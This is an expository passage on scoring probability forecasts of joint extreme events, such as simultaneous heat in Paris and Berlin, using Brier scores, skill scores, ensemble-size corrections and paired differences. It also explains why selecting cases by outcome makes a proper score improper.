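# The Brier score for forecasts of joint exceedances, and permutation tests for comparing two models

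## Joint exceedances and forecasts of their probability

A joint exceedance happens when two or more quantities pass high thresholds on the same occasion, such as extreme heat in two cities on one afternoon, floods on two rivers in one week, or extreme heat and humidity in one town at the same time. The harm often comes from the coincidence. For example, a city in extreme heat may be able to get help from a neighboring city, unless that city is just as hot. Meteorologists and statisticians therefore build models that forecast the probability of joint exceedances, and when two models disagree, they compare them on past cases. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the cases. Because joint exceedances are rare, one model's lead can depend on only a few days. A permutation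 test randomly swaps the two models' labels many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a lead that large.

### Two cities on a hot day

Using daily temperatures in Paris and Berlin over many summers, we can set a threshold for each city at the temperature it exceeds on 5% of summer days. An observation above the threshold is an exceedance. The 5% is the city's marginal probability, the chance that its temperature exceeds its threshold regardless of what happens in the other city. We set the thresholds by percentile because the same temperature may not be equally unusual in both cities. The two thresholds will usually differ in degrees, but each marks a day that is unusually hot for that city.

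A scatter plot can show one dot per day, with the Paris temperature on the horizontal axis and the Berlin temperature on the vertical axis. A vertical line marks the Paris threshold and a horizontal line marks the Berlin threshold. The dots in the top right corner, beyond both lines, are the joint exceedances, and their share of all the dots estimates the joint probability. The cloud of dots stretches towards that corner if heat tends to reach both cities together, while the corner is nearly empty if the two cities' weather is unrelated.

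To score a forecast, we need to know only whether the day's dot lies in the corner. The outcome indicator y equals 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. This turns a question about two temperatures into a yes-or-no question and reduces the forecast to a single number, but it discards information. A day on which Paris beats its threshold by six degrees and Berlin falls a tenth of a degree short counts as 0, just like a cool day. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that if an honest forecast of the simplified quantity gets the best expected score, so does an honest forecast of the full distribution. However, two forecasts that give this event the same probability get the same score, however much they differ on everything else.

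The same approach works for different variables at one place, and for low thresholds as well as high ones. Tedesco, Lenkoski and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Copula Modeling of Extreme Cold and Weak-Wind Events over Europe*, studied winter days when people need a lot of electricity for heating but wind turbines produce little. Their event is a day whose minimum temperature and maximum wind speed both fall below the 10th percentile. Reversing the signs of both variables turns this into a joint exceedance. With many places, the event could require all of them to exceed the threshold or only some share of them. Pic and colleagues summarize this with the fraction of places above the threshold, which equals one when there is a joint exceedance at every place.

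### Identical margins, a twentyfold difference

Suppose two models both give each city its correct 5%. That does not yet fix the joint probability. A model that treats the cities as independent multiplies the margins and gets 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. A model in which Paris and Berlin always have their hot days together gets 0.05, twenty times as much. Over 10,000 summer days the two models, and a third that lies between them, imply these average counts:

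| | Independent | Partly dependent | Perfectly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities exceed | 25 | 200 | 500 |
| Only Paris exceeds | 475 | 300 | 0 |
| Only Berlin exceeds | 475 | 300 | 0 |
| Neither exceeds | 9,025 | 9,200 | 9,500 |

Paris and Berlin each exceed their thresholds on 500 days in every column, but the frequency of joint hot days changes. With 92 days in a summer, it rises from about one every four summers in the first column to four or five every summer in the last.

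*Accounting for Climate Change in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) gives the general range of the joint probability for storm surges at two places on a coast. If the surge at each place exceeds its threshold with probability p, the joint probability lies between p² and p under positive dependence and can fall below p² under negative dependence. Tedesco and colleagues found that cold and weak wind mostly occur together over land but tend to exclude each other over the open sea, so the direction of the dependence should also be checked.

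*Combining regional estimation and historical floods* (2014) estimates that the rivers at two French gauging stations, St Jean and Mialet, pass their ten-year flood levels together about once in 15.5 years. If the rivers were independent, and each had a one-in-ten chance of passing its level in any year, both would do so in the same year only once a century.

Both models give a probability of 5% for Paris and 5% for Berlin, so any score computed on one city alone is the same for both and cannot show which model is right. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which a separate model is used for each location. Together, these models cannot capture spatial correlation, even if each is as good as possible on its own target.

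The same researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a machine-learning weather model called FGN to forecast well at each location separately, and it still learned much of the dependence between locations that joint forecasts require. When they scored forecasts of averages over patches of the map, which depend on how neighbouring places vary together, FGN improved on the earlier model GenCast by 8.7% on average. They suspect FGN learned the dependence because all the randomness in each forecast step comes from one list of 32 random numbers. The network applies these numbers everywhere at once, so it can hardly vary the forecast for one town without varying those for its neighbours. They make clear that a model trained this way is not guaranteed to learn the dependence.

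### Both exceed, or the second given the first

The joint probability P(both exceed) is unconditional: it refers to any summer day. The conditional probability P(Berlin exceeds, given that Paris does) refers only to days when Paris is already hot. Multiplication links them:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{Paris}) \times P(\text{Berlin} \mid \text{Paris})$$

In the partly dependent column of the table, 200 of the 500 hot days in Paris are also hot in Berlin. The conditional probability is therefore 0.4, while the joint probability is 0.02. Confusing the two is an error by a factor of twenty, and it is easy to make, because "the chance that Berlin is hot too" could mean either. Conditions can also accumulate. In their study of European heat, Koh, Steinfeld and Martius (2025), in *Using spatial extreme-value theory with machine learning*, take the probability that a second place exceeds, given that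 a first one does and that the region as a whole is unusually hot. (Choosing days by a condition that only the outcome reveals also affects whether their scores make a fair comparison.)

Conditional probability is the usual measure of tail dependence, the tendency of extremes at different places or in different variables to occur together. The tail dependence coefficient, χ, is the limit of this probability as both thresholds rise together, so that each city exceeds its threshold on 5% of days, then 1%, then 0.1%. The two quantities are asymptotically dependent if χ is above zero and asymptotically independent if χ is zero. *Sparse Structures for Multivariate Extremes* (2020) shows both patterns in data, with the conditional probability settling at a positive level for two stations close together and falling towards zero for two stations far apart.

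Asymptotic independence is much weaker than independence. Suppose the two temperatures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5. The conditional probability is then about 0.24 at the 5% thresholds, 0.13 at the 1% thresholds and 0.05 at the 0.1% thresholds, and it tends to zero as the thresholds rise. But even at the 0.1% thresholds, a joint exceedance is about fifty times as likely as it would be if the cities were independent. Multiplying the marginal probabilities because χ = 0 would therefore give a joint probability that is far too low at every threshold that matters in practice.

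The conditional probability can be checked against observations only at a finite threshold. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) writes this finite-threshold probability as χ(u) to distinguish it from the limit. The limit matters when a model has to extrapolate beyond the record. *Log-Laplace Nuggets for Fully Bayesian Fitting of Spatial Extremes Models* (2026) says that distinguishing the two kinds of tail is still a central challenge, especially for extrapolation.

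### How a model arrives at a joint probability

Some models supply a formula. A copula is a function that takes the marginal probabilities, together with a description of the dependence, and returns the joint probability. This lets a modeller settle the margins first and the dependence afterwards. Tedesco and colleagues used the month and the prevailing weather pattern to estimate the chance of a cold day and the chance of a weak-wind day, then combined the two with a Gaussian copula, which for two variables needs only a correlation. With both margins at 0.05, a Gaussian copula returns 0.0025 for correlation 0, about 0.012 for correlation 0.5, and 0.05 for correlation 1. Extreme-value models start instead from theory about what the highest observations look like in the limit. In the Brown–Resnick model that Koh and colleagues use, the conditional probability for two places approaches

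$$2\left(1-\Phi\left(\sqrt{\gamma/2}\right)\right)$$

as the thresholds rise. Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and γ is a quantity that grows with the distance between the places. The limit is 1 when γ is 0, and about 0.32 when γ is 2.

The Brown–Resnick limit χ is positive at any finite distance, whereas under a Gaussian copula χ is zero for every correlation below 1. Two modellers could therefore agree on the margins, and roughly on how often the cities exceed the 5% thresholds together, but disagree about joint exceedances at higher thresholds.

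Joint forecasts for more sites require more assumptions. To find the probability that 50 sites all exceed their thresholds together, *Modeling Extreme Events* (2024) sorts the sites into five clusters and multiplies the clusters' probabilities as if the clusters were independent, while noting some signs that they are not. A formula is useful at this scale because it can handle tiny probabilities. Belzile, Hazra and Yadav (2023), in *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes*, faced a similar 50-dimensional problem in a data competition. The organisers had supplied the margins, so only the dependence had to be modelled, and the probabilities were so small that straightforward simulation gave inaccurate estimates.

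Other models work by simulation. A weather model produces many possible versions of the same day, each a complete map of temperatures, and the forecaster counts the share of maps in which both cities exceed their thresholds. Every map contains both cities, so the dependence between them needs no separate step. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) applies this kind of counting to a single threshold at Shreveport, Louisiana. In a set of 58 simulated forecasts, called an ensemble, 10 (17%) passed the threshold. In an ensemble of 7,424, which a machine-learning model made computationally feasible, 1,340 (18%) did. The two estimates are close, but the larger ensemble's is more precise. If the simulations behave like independent draws, its standard error is less than half a percentage point, compared with about five points for the smaller ensemble.

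This method quickly becomes unreliable as joint events get rarer. If the true joint probability is 0.0025, about 86% of 58-member ensembles will contain no joint exceedance, and the forecast will be zero. With 56 members, the ensemble size Alet and colleagues evaluated, the smallest forecast above zero is 1/56, or about 0.018, which is seven times too high. A similar case occurred in Kansas City on August 23, 2023, when the temperature reached about 34°C with a dew point (a measure of humidity) of about 25°C. According to *Huge Ensembles Part II*, no member of the conventional ensemble from the European weather centre ECMWF reached both values ten days ahead, but some of the huge ensemble's 7,424 members did.

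Even single temperatures fall outside the range of small ensembles fairly often. Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, report that about 6% of observed land temperatures that summer fell outside the range of the conventional 50-member ensemble, against 0.6% for the huge 7,424-member one. Some of that improvement comes from ensemble size alone, since the highest of 7,424 values will tend to exceed the highest of 50 whatever the model's quality. Determining whether the probabilities themselves are better requires scoring the forecasts.

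### Two models, the same days, few events

A forecaster compares two models on days that were not used to fit either one. Each of these days is a test case with a probability from model A, a probability from model B, and one outcome, y. Both models are tested on the same days, so neither benefits from a summer that is easier to forecast. Few of the test cases are joint exceedances. Five summers supply 460 test cases, which contain on average about one joint exceedance if the joint probability is 0.0025 and about nine if it is 0.02. Some of those nine will probably be consecutive days of the same heatwave.

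Counting the days on which each model's forecast was closer to the outcome can favor the worse model. Suppose the true probability of a joint exceedance is 0.02 every day, model B forecasts 0.02, and model A forecasts 0.0025. A's forecast is slightly closer to the outcome on the 98% of days without a joint exceedance, so A wins the count even though B forecasts the true probability. The comparison must also account for the size of the gap between forecast and outcome, and B's advantage then comes entirely from the few days on which y equals 1.

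Suppose B scores better than A over the five summers. The test period contains only nine events, so A might have scored better over another five summers. Statisticians address this doubt by provisionally assuming a null hypothesis, here that neither model is better and B's lead reflects which days happened to fall in the test period. The p-value is the probability of a lead at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

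For example, the null hypothesis might be that a coin is fair. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time, so nine heads are good reason to doubt that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives seven or more heads about 17% of the time, so if seven come up, ten tosses are too few to tell whether the coin is fair or loaded.

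## The Brier score and its average over test cases

For a forecast probability f and an outcome indicator y, the Brier score of one test case is

$$(f-y)^2$$

Suppose a model gives a joint exceedance in Paris and Berlin a probability of 0.2. If the event happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and if it does not, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. Lower is better. A forecast of certainty scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. We cannot judge a forecast of 0.2 from one day, because an event with that probability happens on only one such day in five, so forecasters average the score over n test cases:

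$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)^2$$

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under many earlier systems, a forecaster could gain more by working out how different forecasts would score than by studying the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) argued that this problem disappears when forecasters state probabilities and are penalized by the squared error of those probabilities.

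Brier's formula differs slightly from the modern one because it adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. For rain, it adds the squared error in the probability of rain to the squared error in the probability of no rain. These two errors are always equal, so Brier's score is twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. His ten example forecasts of rain score 0.19 in his form and 0.095 in the modern one. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, attributes the factor of two to tradition. The factor cannot change which of two models scores better, but it matters when comparing scores from different publications.

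### Why the true probability scores best

Let p be the true probability of the event on a given day. With probability p the event happens and the forecast scores (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the forecast scores f². The expected score is therefore

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 \;=\; p-2pf+f^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the term (f − p)², which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score proper, and every other forecast does worse, which makes it strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend such scores because they encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Forecasters who do not know p can replace it with their own belief, and by the same algebra, stating that belief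 gives the best score they can expect.

Squaring the difference is essential. If we scored forecasts by the plain distance between f and y, the expected score would be p + f(1 − 2p), which is lowest at f = 0 whenever p is below one half. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use this linear score as an example of one that rewards hedging. If the true joint probability is 0.02, always forecasting 0 gives an expected distance of 0.02, while forecasting the true probability gives 0.039. A comparison based on plain distance would therefore favour whichever model gave joint exceedances the lowest probabilities.

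The true probability changes from day to day, but Lindgren shows that the mean of a proper score is still proper when every test case has a different true probability. However, in *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), a mathematician who has run football prediction tournaments at the University of York points out that if there is a prize for the best mean score, players who are slightly behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate. A player who believes that Brazil has a 55% chance of winning may declare 100%, because an honest forecast would probably leave them in second place. To prevent this, he advises organisers to collect all the forecasts in advance.

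### The part of the score that no forecaster can remove

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), because the outcome is still uncertain. This minimum expected score is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.0196 when p is 0.02 and to about 0.0025 when p is 0.0025. Rare events therefore produce low Brier scores whether or not the forecasts are good.

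The penalty for a wrong probability can be tiny by comparison. Suppose again that the true joint probability is 0.02, and that a model forecasts 0.0025 because it treats Paris and Berlin as independent. The forecast is too low by a factor of eight, but the penalty is only (0.0025 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.0003. This raises the expected score from 0.0196 to 0.0199, an increase of less than 2%. The penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, so it would be the same for a forecast of 0.4825 when the true probability is 0.5.

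The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose that a tenth of summer days fall in heatwaves, and that the probability of a joint exceedance is 0.2 on those days and zero on all others, so that 2% of days overall are joint exceedances. A forecaster who cannot predict heatwaves does best by forecasting 0.02 every day, which gives an expected score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A forecaster who can predict them forecasts 0.2 on heatwave days and 0 on the rest, which lowers the expected score to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. In general, knowing each day's probability lowers the expected score by the variance of those probabilities across days.

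### Reference forecasts and the skill score

A Brier score of 0.02 could be excellent or worthless, so we need a reference to compare it with. One reference is to forecast 0.5 every time, which scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. A better one is the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event, which meteorologists call climatology. If the event happens in a share ȳ of the test cases, always forecasting ȳ scores ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is the best score a constant forecast can get on those cases.

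Brier illustrates this with ten forecasts, for occasions on three of which it rained. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 in his doubled form, against 0.19 for the actual forecasts. A constant forecast of 0.2, taken from past records, would have scored 0.44. The standard of 0.3 is slightly unfair because a forecaster does not know in advance how wet the test period will be.

When 2% of days are joint exceedances, 0.25 is an absurdly easy standard to beat, as these expected scores show:

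| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.2500 |
| Always 0 | 0.0200 |
| Always 0.0025 (cities treated as independent) | 0.0199 |
| Always 0.02 (the base rate) | 0.0196 |
| 0.2 in heatwaves, 0 otherwise | 0.0160 |

The Brier skill score expresses a model's improvement as a share of the reference score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and negative for worse ones. With the base rate as the reference, the heatwave forecaster in the table has a skill of about 0.18, which looks poor for someone who knows the true probability every day. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects more generally that a skill of 1 would require knowing the outcome itself, which is usually impossible, so the skill score does not measure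 how much of the possible improvement a forecaster has achieved.

Dividing by the reference score also introduces a bias. Suppose two equally good models score 0.1 and 0.2 in one test period and 0.2 and 0.1 in the next. The differences average to zero, but the skill of the first model relative to the second is 0.5 in one period and −1 in the other, which averages to −0.25. Wheatcroft simulated pairs of equally good forecasters and found that the skill score was biased in finite samples, while the plain difference in scores showed no sign of bias. The skill score can also be undefined when events are rare. If the reference is the event frequency in the test period and no event occurs, the reference score is zero. With a joint probability of 0.0025 and 460 independent days, that would happen about 32% of the time.

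Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score is also improper when its reference is calculated from the test outcomes, except in the limit of a very large sample. They also prove that no proper score of the Brier kind, averaged case by case, can give all constant forecasts the same expected score. Skill therefore has no single zero point, and whether a model looks skilful can depend on which unskilled reference is used. As one solution, they suggest dropping the word "skill" and comparing the models' raw scores in pairs.

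The raw scores must come from the same cases, however. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, warn that average scores from different sets of cases may not be comparable, because some weather is harder to predict. A skill score does not fully solve this problem. The base-rate score is 0.25 in a wet place where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 in a dry place where it rains on one day in ten. Missing the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to a forecast's average score in both places, but this is 4% of the base-rate score in the wet place and 11% in the dry one. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and different frequencies.

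### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two models can have the same Brier score for different reasons, and a split published by Murphy in 1973 helps to tell them apart. We group the test cases by forecast value. Group k contains n_k cases with the forecast f_k, and the event happened in a share ȳ_k of them. Then

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

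Reliability is zero if the event happened as often as forecast, for example on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.2. Despite its name, a larger value means a less reliable forecast. Resolution is large if the event was much more frequent after some forecasts than after others. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the base rate, so it is the same for every model on the same test cases and cannot explain why one model beats another.

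Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the decomposition from the scores of three forecasts: the original, a recalibrated version that replaces each forecast value with the event frequency in its group, and the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score. His example uses forecasts of whether each European summer from 1983 to 2009 would be warmer than the one before. The original forecasts scored 0.139, the recalibrated ones 0.116 and the base rate 0.241. This gives a reliability of about 0.023 and a resolution of 0.125, so most of the original forecasts' score came from uncertainty they could not resolve rather than from poor calibration.

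These 27 summers fell into five groups of four to eight, and the recalibration was scored on the same outcomes it was fitted to. When Siegert recalibrated with a smooth curve instead of group frequencies, the reliability term fell from 0.023 to 0.010. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* confirms that the split, when calculated from a finite sample, overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. With only a few joint exceedances spread across the groups, the terms are better suited to rough diagnosis than to ranking models.

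### Probabilities counted from simulations

So far f has been the exact probability that a model implies. A weather model that works by simulation gives only an estimate of it. If K of M simulations contain a joint exceedance, the forecast is K/M, which varies around f by chance. For independent simulations, the variance of K/M is f(1 − f)/M. The chance error in K/M averages to zero and has nothing to do with the outcome, so its variance simply adds to the expected score:

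$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2+\frac{f(1-f)}{M}$$

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) give this result in *On the effect of ensemble size* and warn that one system may appear better only because it has more simulations. The extra term can change which model scores better on joint exceedances. Suppose the true probability is 0.02 and a simulation model has it exactly right but runs only 56 simulations. Its expected score is 0.0196 + 0.0196/56 = 0.01995. The model that treats the cities as independent calculates a probability of 0.0025 from a formula, without simulation error, and has an expected score of 0.01991. The wrong model therefore scores better on average, and the right model needs more than 64 simulations to score better than it. With the 7,424 simulations of the huge ensemble discussed earlier, the extra term would be less than 0.000003.

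Giving both models the same number of simulations removes only part of the problem. For a rare event, f(1 − f)/M is smaller when f is smaller, so a model gets a better expected score by simulating the event less often than it really occurs. Ferro works this out in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* for an event with a true probability of 0.25. The best expected score goes to a model that simulates the event with a probability of 0 if it has two simulations, 0.17 if it has four, and 0.21 if it has eight. The same calculation for a joint exceedance with a true probability of 0.02 and 56 simulations gives about 0.011, little more than half the true probability. If the true probability is 0.0025, the best expected score with 56 simulations goes to a model that never simulates the event.

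There is a simple correction. From each day's score, we subtract

$$\frac{\frac{K}{M}\left(1-\frac{K}{M}\right)}{M-1}$$

On average, this correction removes exactly f(1 − f)/M, so the result estimates the score the model would get with unlimited simulations. It requires at least two simulations. On a day without a joint exceedance, a model that produced the event in one simulation gets the same score as a model that produced it in none. Ferro shows that this is necessary, because otherwise a model could score better by never simulating a rare event.

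Ferro cites an earlier comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts in which the correction lowered the scores by about 5% and usually left the forecasts' ranking unchanged. When the ranking did change, the difference in scores was small relative to its standard error. The correction could matter more for joint exceedances, where the difference in scores between models may be smaller than the correction.

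Whether to correct the score depends on the purpose of the comparison. The corrected score is the relevant one for judging the weather model itself. If the public will receive the raw share from 56 simulations, the uncorrected score measures the quality of that forecast. The correction also assumes that the simulations are independent, or at least uncorrelated. Ferro found that no single useful score is fair for every kind of dependence between them.

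### The paired score difference

Let a and b be the probabilities that models A and B give for the same test case. The paired score difference is A's score minus B's:

$$d=(a-y)^2-(b-y)^2=(a-b)(a+b-2y)$$

The second form follows from the rule that the difference of two squares is the difference of the two numbers times their sum. Lower scores are better, so a positive d favours B. If the event does not happen, d is a² − b², which favours the model with the lower forecast. If it happens, d is (b − a)(2 − a − b), which favours the model with the higher forecast.

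For rare events, d differs greatly in size between these two cases. If A always forecasts 0.0025 and B always forecasts 0.02, then d is about −0.0004 on a day without a joint exceedance and about +0.0346 on a day with one. One event therefore offsets nearly 88 days without one. B has the better average score over the test period if the event frequency is above 0.01125, the midpoint of the two forecasts. In 460 days, that means six events or more.

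The expected value of d is (a − p)² − (b − p)². The irreducible part, p(1 − p), cancels, which leaves only the difference between the two models' penalties. The mean of d over all the test cases is A's mean score minus B's, so pairing does not change the size of the lead, but it does make the uncertainty in the lead easier to judge. The two models' scores on a given day depend on the same outcome, and Lindgren recommends working with the differences because this takes the dependence into account.

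MacKay uses the same formula to estimate how large a lead luck can produce. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean scores over 100 separate questions is at most 0.1/√100 = 0.01. A lead of more than 0.02 would then be hard to attribute to chance. MacKay won his department's tournament for the 64-match 2010 World Cup by 0.002. The runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds, and MacKay concluded that his own win was probably luck.

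### Six days, two models

The following example has only six test cases, three of them with an event, so that we can do the arithmetic by hand. Joint exceedances are normally much rarer than this.

| Day | Outcome y | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's score | B's score | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
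| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.417 | 0.258 | 0.132 | 0.127 |

On day 1, for example, the formula gives d = (0.2 − 0.5)(0.2 + 0.5 − 2) = 0.39, which matches 0.64 − 0.25.

B's forecast is higher than A's on every day, so B scores better on the three days with an event and worse on the other three. B's gains total 0.92 and its losses only 0.16. Dividing the net gain of 0.76 by the six days gives B's average lead of 0.127.

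The base rate in this sample is 0.5, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. A did slightly worse because its probabilities were too low overall, although they were higher on average on days with an event (0.3) than on days without one (0.13). Relative to the base-rate forecast, A's skill is −0.03 and B's is 0.47.

B has a resolution of 0.25 in Murphy's decomposition, the highest possible value here, because days with the same forecast from B always had the same outcome. Recalibration would therefore make B's forecasts perfect on these six days. However, two of B's four groups contain only one day, and a single-day group always has an event frequency of 0 or 1. The data are also too few to establish B's lead, since one in eight of the possible label swaps gives B a lead at least as large as the observed one.

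## Which cases may be scored

The 460 test cases from five summers in Paris and Berlin contain about nine joint exceedances. The models should be compared on all 460 cases, because scoring only the days with a joint exceedance favors forecasts that are too high. On those days y equals 1, so the Brier score is (f − 1)² and the best possible forecast is 1. A forecaster who forecast a probability of 1 every day would score a perfect 0, while one who forecast the true probability of 0.02 would score 0.96. Over all days, their expected scores are 0.98 and 0.0196, respectively.

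Comparing two models on event days alone fails for the same reason. The model with the higher forecast always scores better on an event day, so the comparison can show which model gave higher probabilities but not which gave better ones. In the six-day example, B's average score on the three event days is 0.19 and A's is about 0.50. A constant forecast of 1 beats both on those days with a score of 0. Over all six days, however, it scores 0.5, which is worse than either model.

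Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public often judges forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If forecasts are judged only when a disaster occurs, a forecaster must choose between giving honest probabilities and always predicting disaster, which is the dilemma of the title.

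### Weights that depend on the outcome

A milder approach keeps all the days but gives event days more weight. This fails too. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that a proper score becomes improper when we multiply it by a weight that varies with the outcome. Forecasters then do best if they multiply their true probabilities by the same weights and rescale them to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, weight w₁ on event days and weight w₀ on the others, the best forecast is

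$$f=\frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p+w_0\,(1-p)}$$

If the true joint probability p is 0.02 and event days count ten times as much as other days, the best forecast is about 0.17. If event days count 49 times as much, it is 0.5. Scoring only event days gives the other days a weight w₀ of zero, so the best forecast is 1 however small p is.

An analyst can also introduce the weights without noticing, by keeping every event day but only a random tenth of the others to save computing time or balance the test set. Each event day then counts ten times as much relative to the other days, and the best forecast is again 0.17 instead of 0.02.

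### How an extremist wins

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it exactly. Another knew only the long-run average and always forecast 0. The third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it, a huge exaggeration for a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean squared errors were:

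| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error was ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but the smallest of the three on the highest outcomes. Outcomes are usually that high because the unpredictable noise was large and positive, so honest forecasts tend to be too low in these cases. When the researchers made the predictable part dominant, the perfect forecaster had the smallest error on the highest outcomes as well. Scoring only the highest outcomes is therefore most misleading for events that are hard to predict, as joint exceedances usually are several days ahead.

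The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model that allowed volatility to change over time scored best of the four tested. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation, that model scored worse than a simpler one with constant volatility. The restricted scores also gave the absurd result that all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

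### Selecting days by what was already known

Selection is harmless if it uses only information that forecasters had when they issued their forecasts. For example, we could score only July and August, or only days that follow a hot day in Paris. Stating the true probability is still the best strategy on each remaining day, because the event may or may not happen. It is no longer the best strategy if we drop the days without an event, because that removes one of the two possible outcomes.

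Lerch and colleagues add that it is safe to select days by the forecast itself, as we do when we check a model's reliability. But when we compare two models, A and B, selecting days by A's forecasts alone can bias the comparison. Days on which A's forecast is high include many on which A overshot, whereas B may have overshot on other days. Selecting days by the calendar or the previous day's weather treats both models alike.

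A mixed rule, which scores a day if either the forecast or the outcome was extreme, does not avoid the dilemma. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, cite *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* for this finding. Suppose a day is scored if the event happened or if the model's forecast was at least 0.5. A model that always forecasts the true probability of 0.02 is then scored only on event days, and its Brier score averages 0.96. A model that always forecasts 0.5 is scored on every day and averages 0.25, so the exaggerated forecast again gets the lower, and therefore better, score.

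### Scoring Berlin when Paris is hot

For joint exceedances, we may select cases by outcome in one limited way. Suppose each model gives a probability q that Berlin exceeds its threshold, given that Paris exceeds its own. We can score q against Berlin's outcome on only the days when Paris exceeded. Berlin may or may not exceed on those days, so the best forecast is the true conditional probability, which is 0.4 in the partly dependent example. The score is proper for q because q is the forecast for exactly those days.

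If we score only the days when Paris exceeds its threshold, we must first divide each model's joint probability by its probability for Paris, which gives the probability that Berlin exceeds its threshold when Paris does. Scoring the joint probability itself would penalize an honest forecaster. The honest joint forecast is 0.02, but Berlin exceeds its threshold on 40% of these days, so scoring 0.02 instead of 0.4 would add (0.02 − 0.4)² ≈ 0.14 to the forecaster's expected Brier score.

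Even then, the score does not reflect errors in the forecast for Paris. Suppose models A and B both give the correct conditional probability of 0.4, but A gives Paris its true 5% while B gives it 0.5%. B's joint probability is 0.002, ten times too low, yet both models have an expected conditional score of 0.24. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) proves the general result. If we restrict a forecast to a region of outcomes, rescale it to add up to 1 there, and apply a proper score whenever the outcome falls in the region, the resulting score is still proper but does not depend on the probability the forecaster gave to the region. The same limit applies to the European heat forecasts of Koh and colleagues, which are conditional on the whole area being unusually hot.

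Holzmann and Klar also prove that adding a proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region repairs the omission. Let g be the forecast probability that Paris exceeds, and let x and z equal 1 if Paris and Berlin exceed and 0 if they do not. With Brier scores, the combined score is

$$(g-x)^2+x\,(q-z)^2$$

The first term counts every day, and the second counts only on days when Paris exceeds the threshold. A's expected score is now 0.0595 and B's is 0.0615, so the better model, A, gets the better score. Reporting the terms separately also shows whether a model is weak in its forecast for Paris or in the dependence between the cities.

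### Fixing the thresholds in advance

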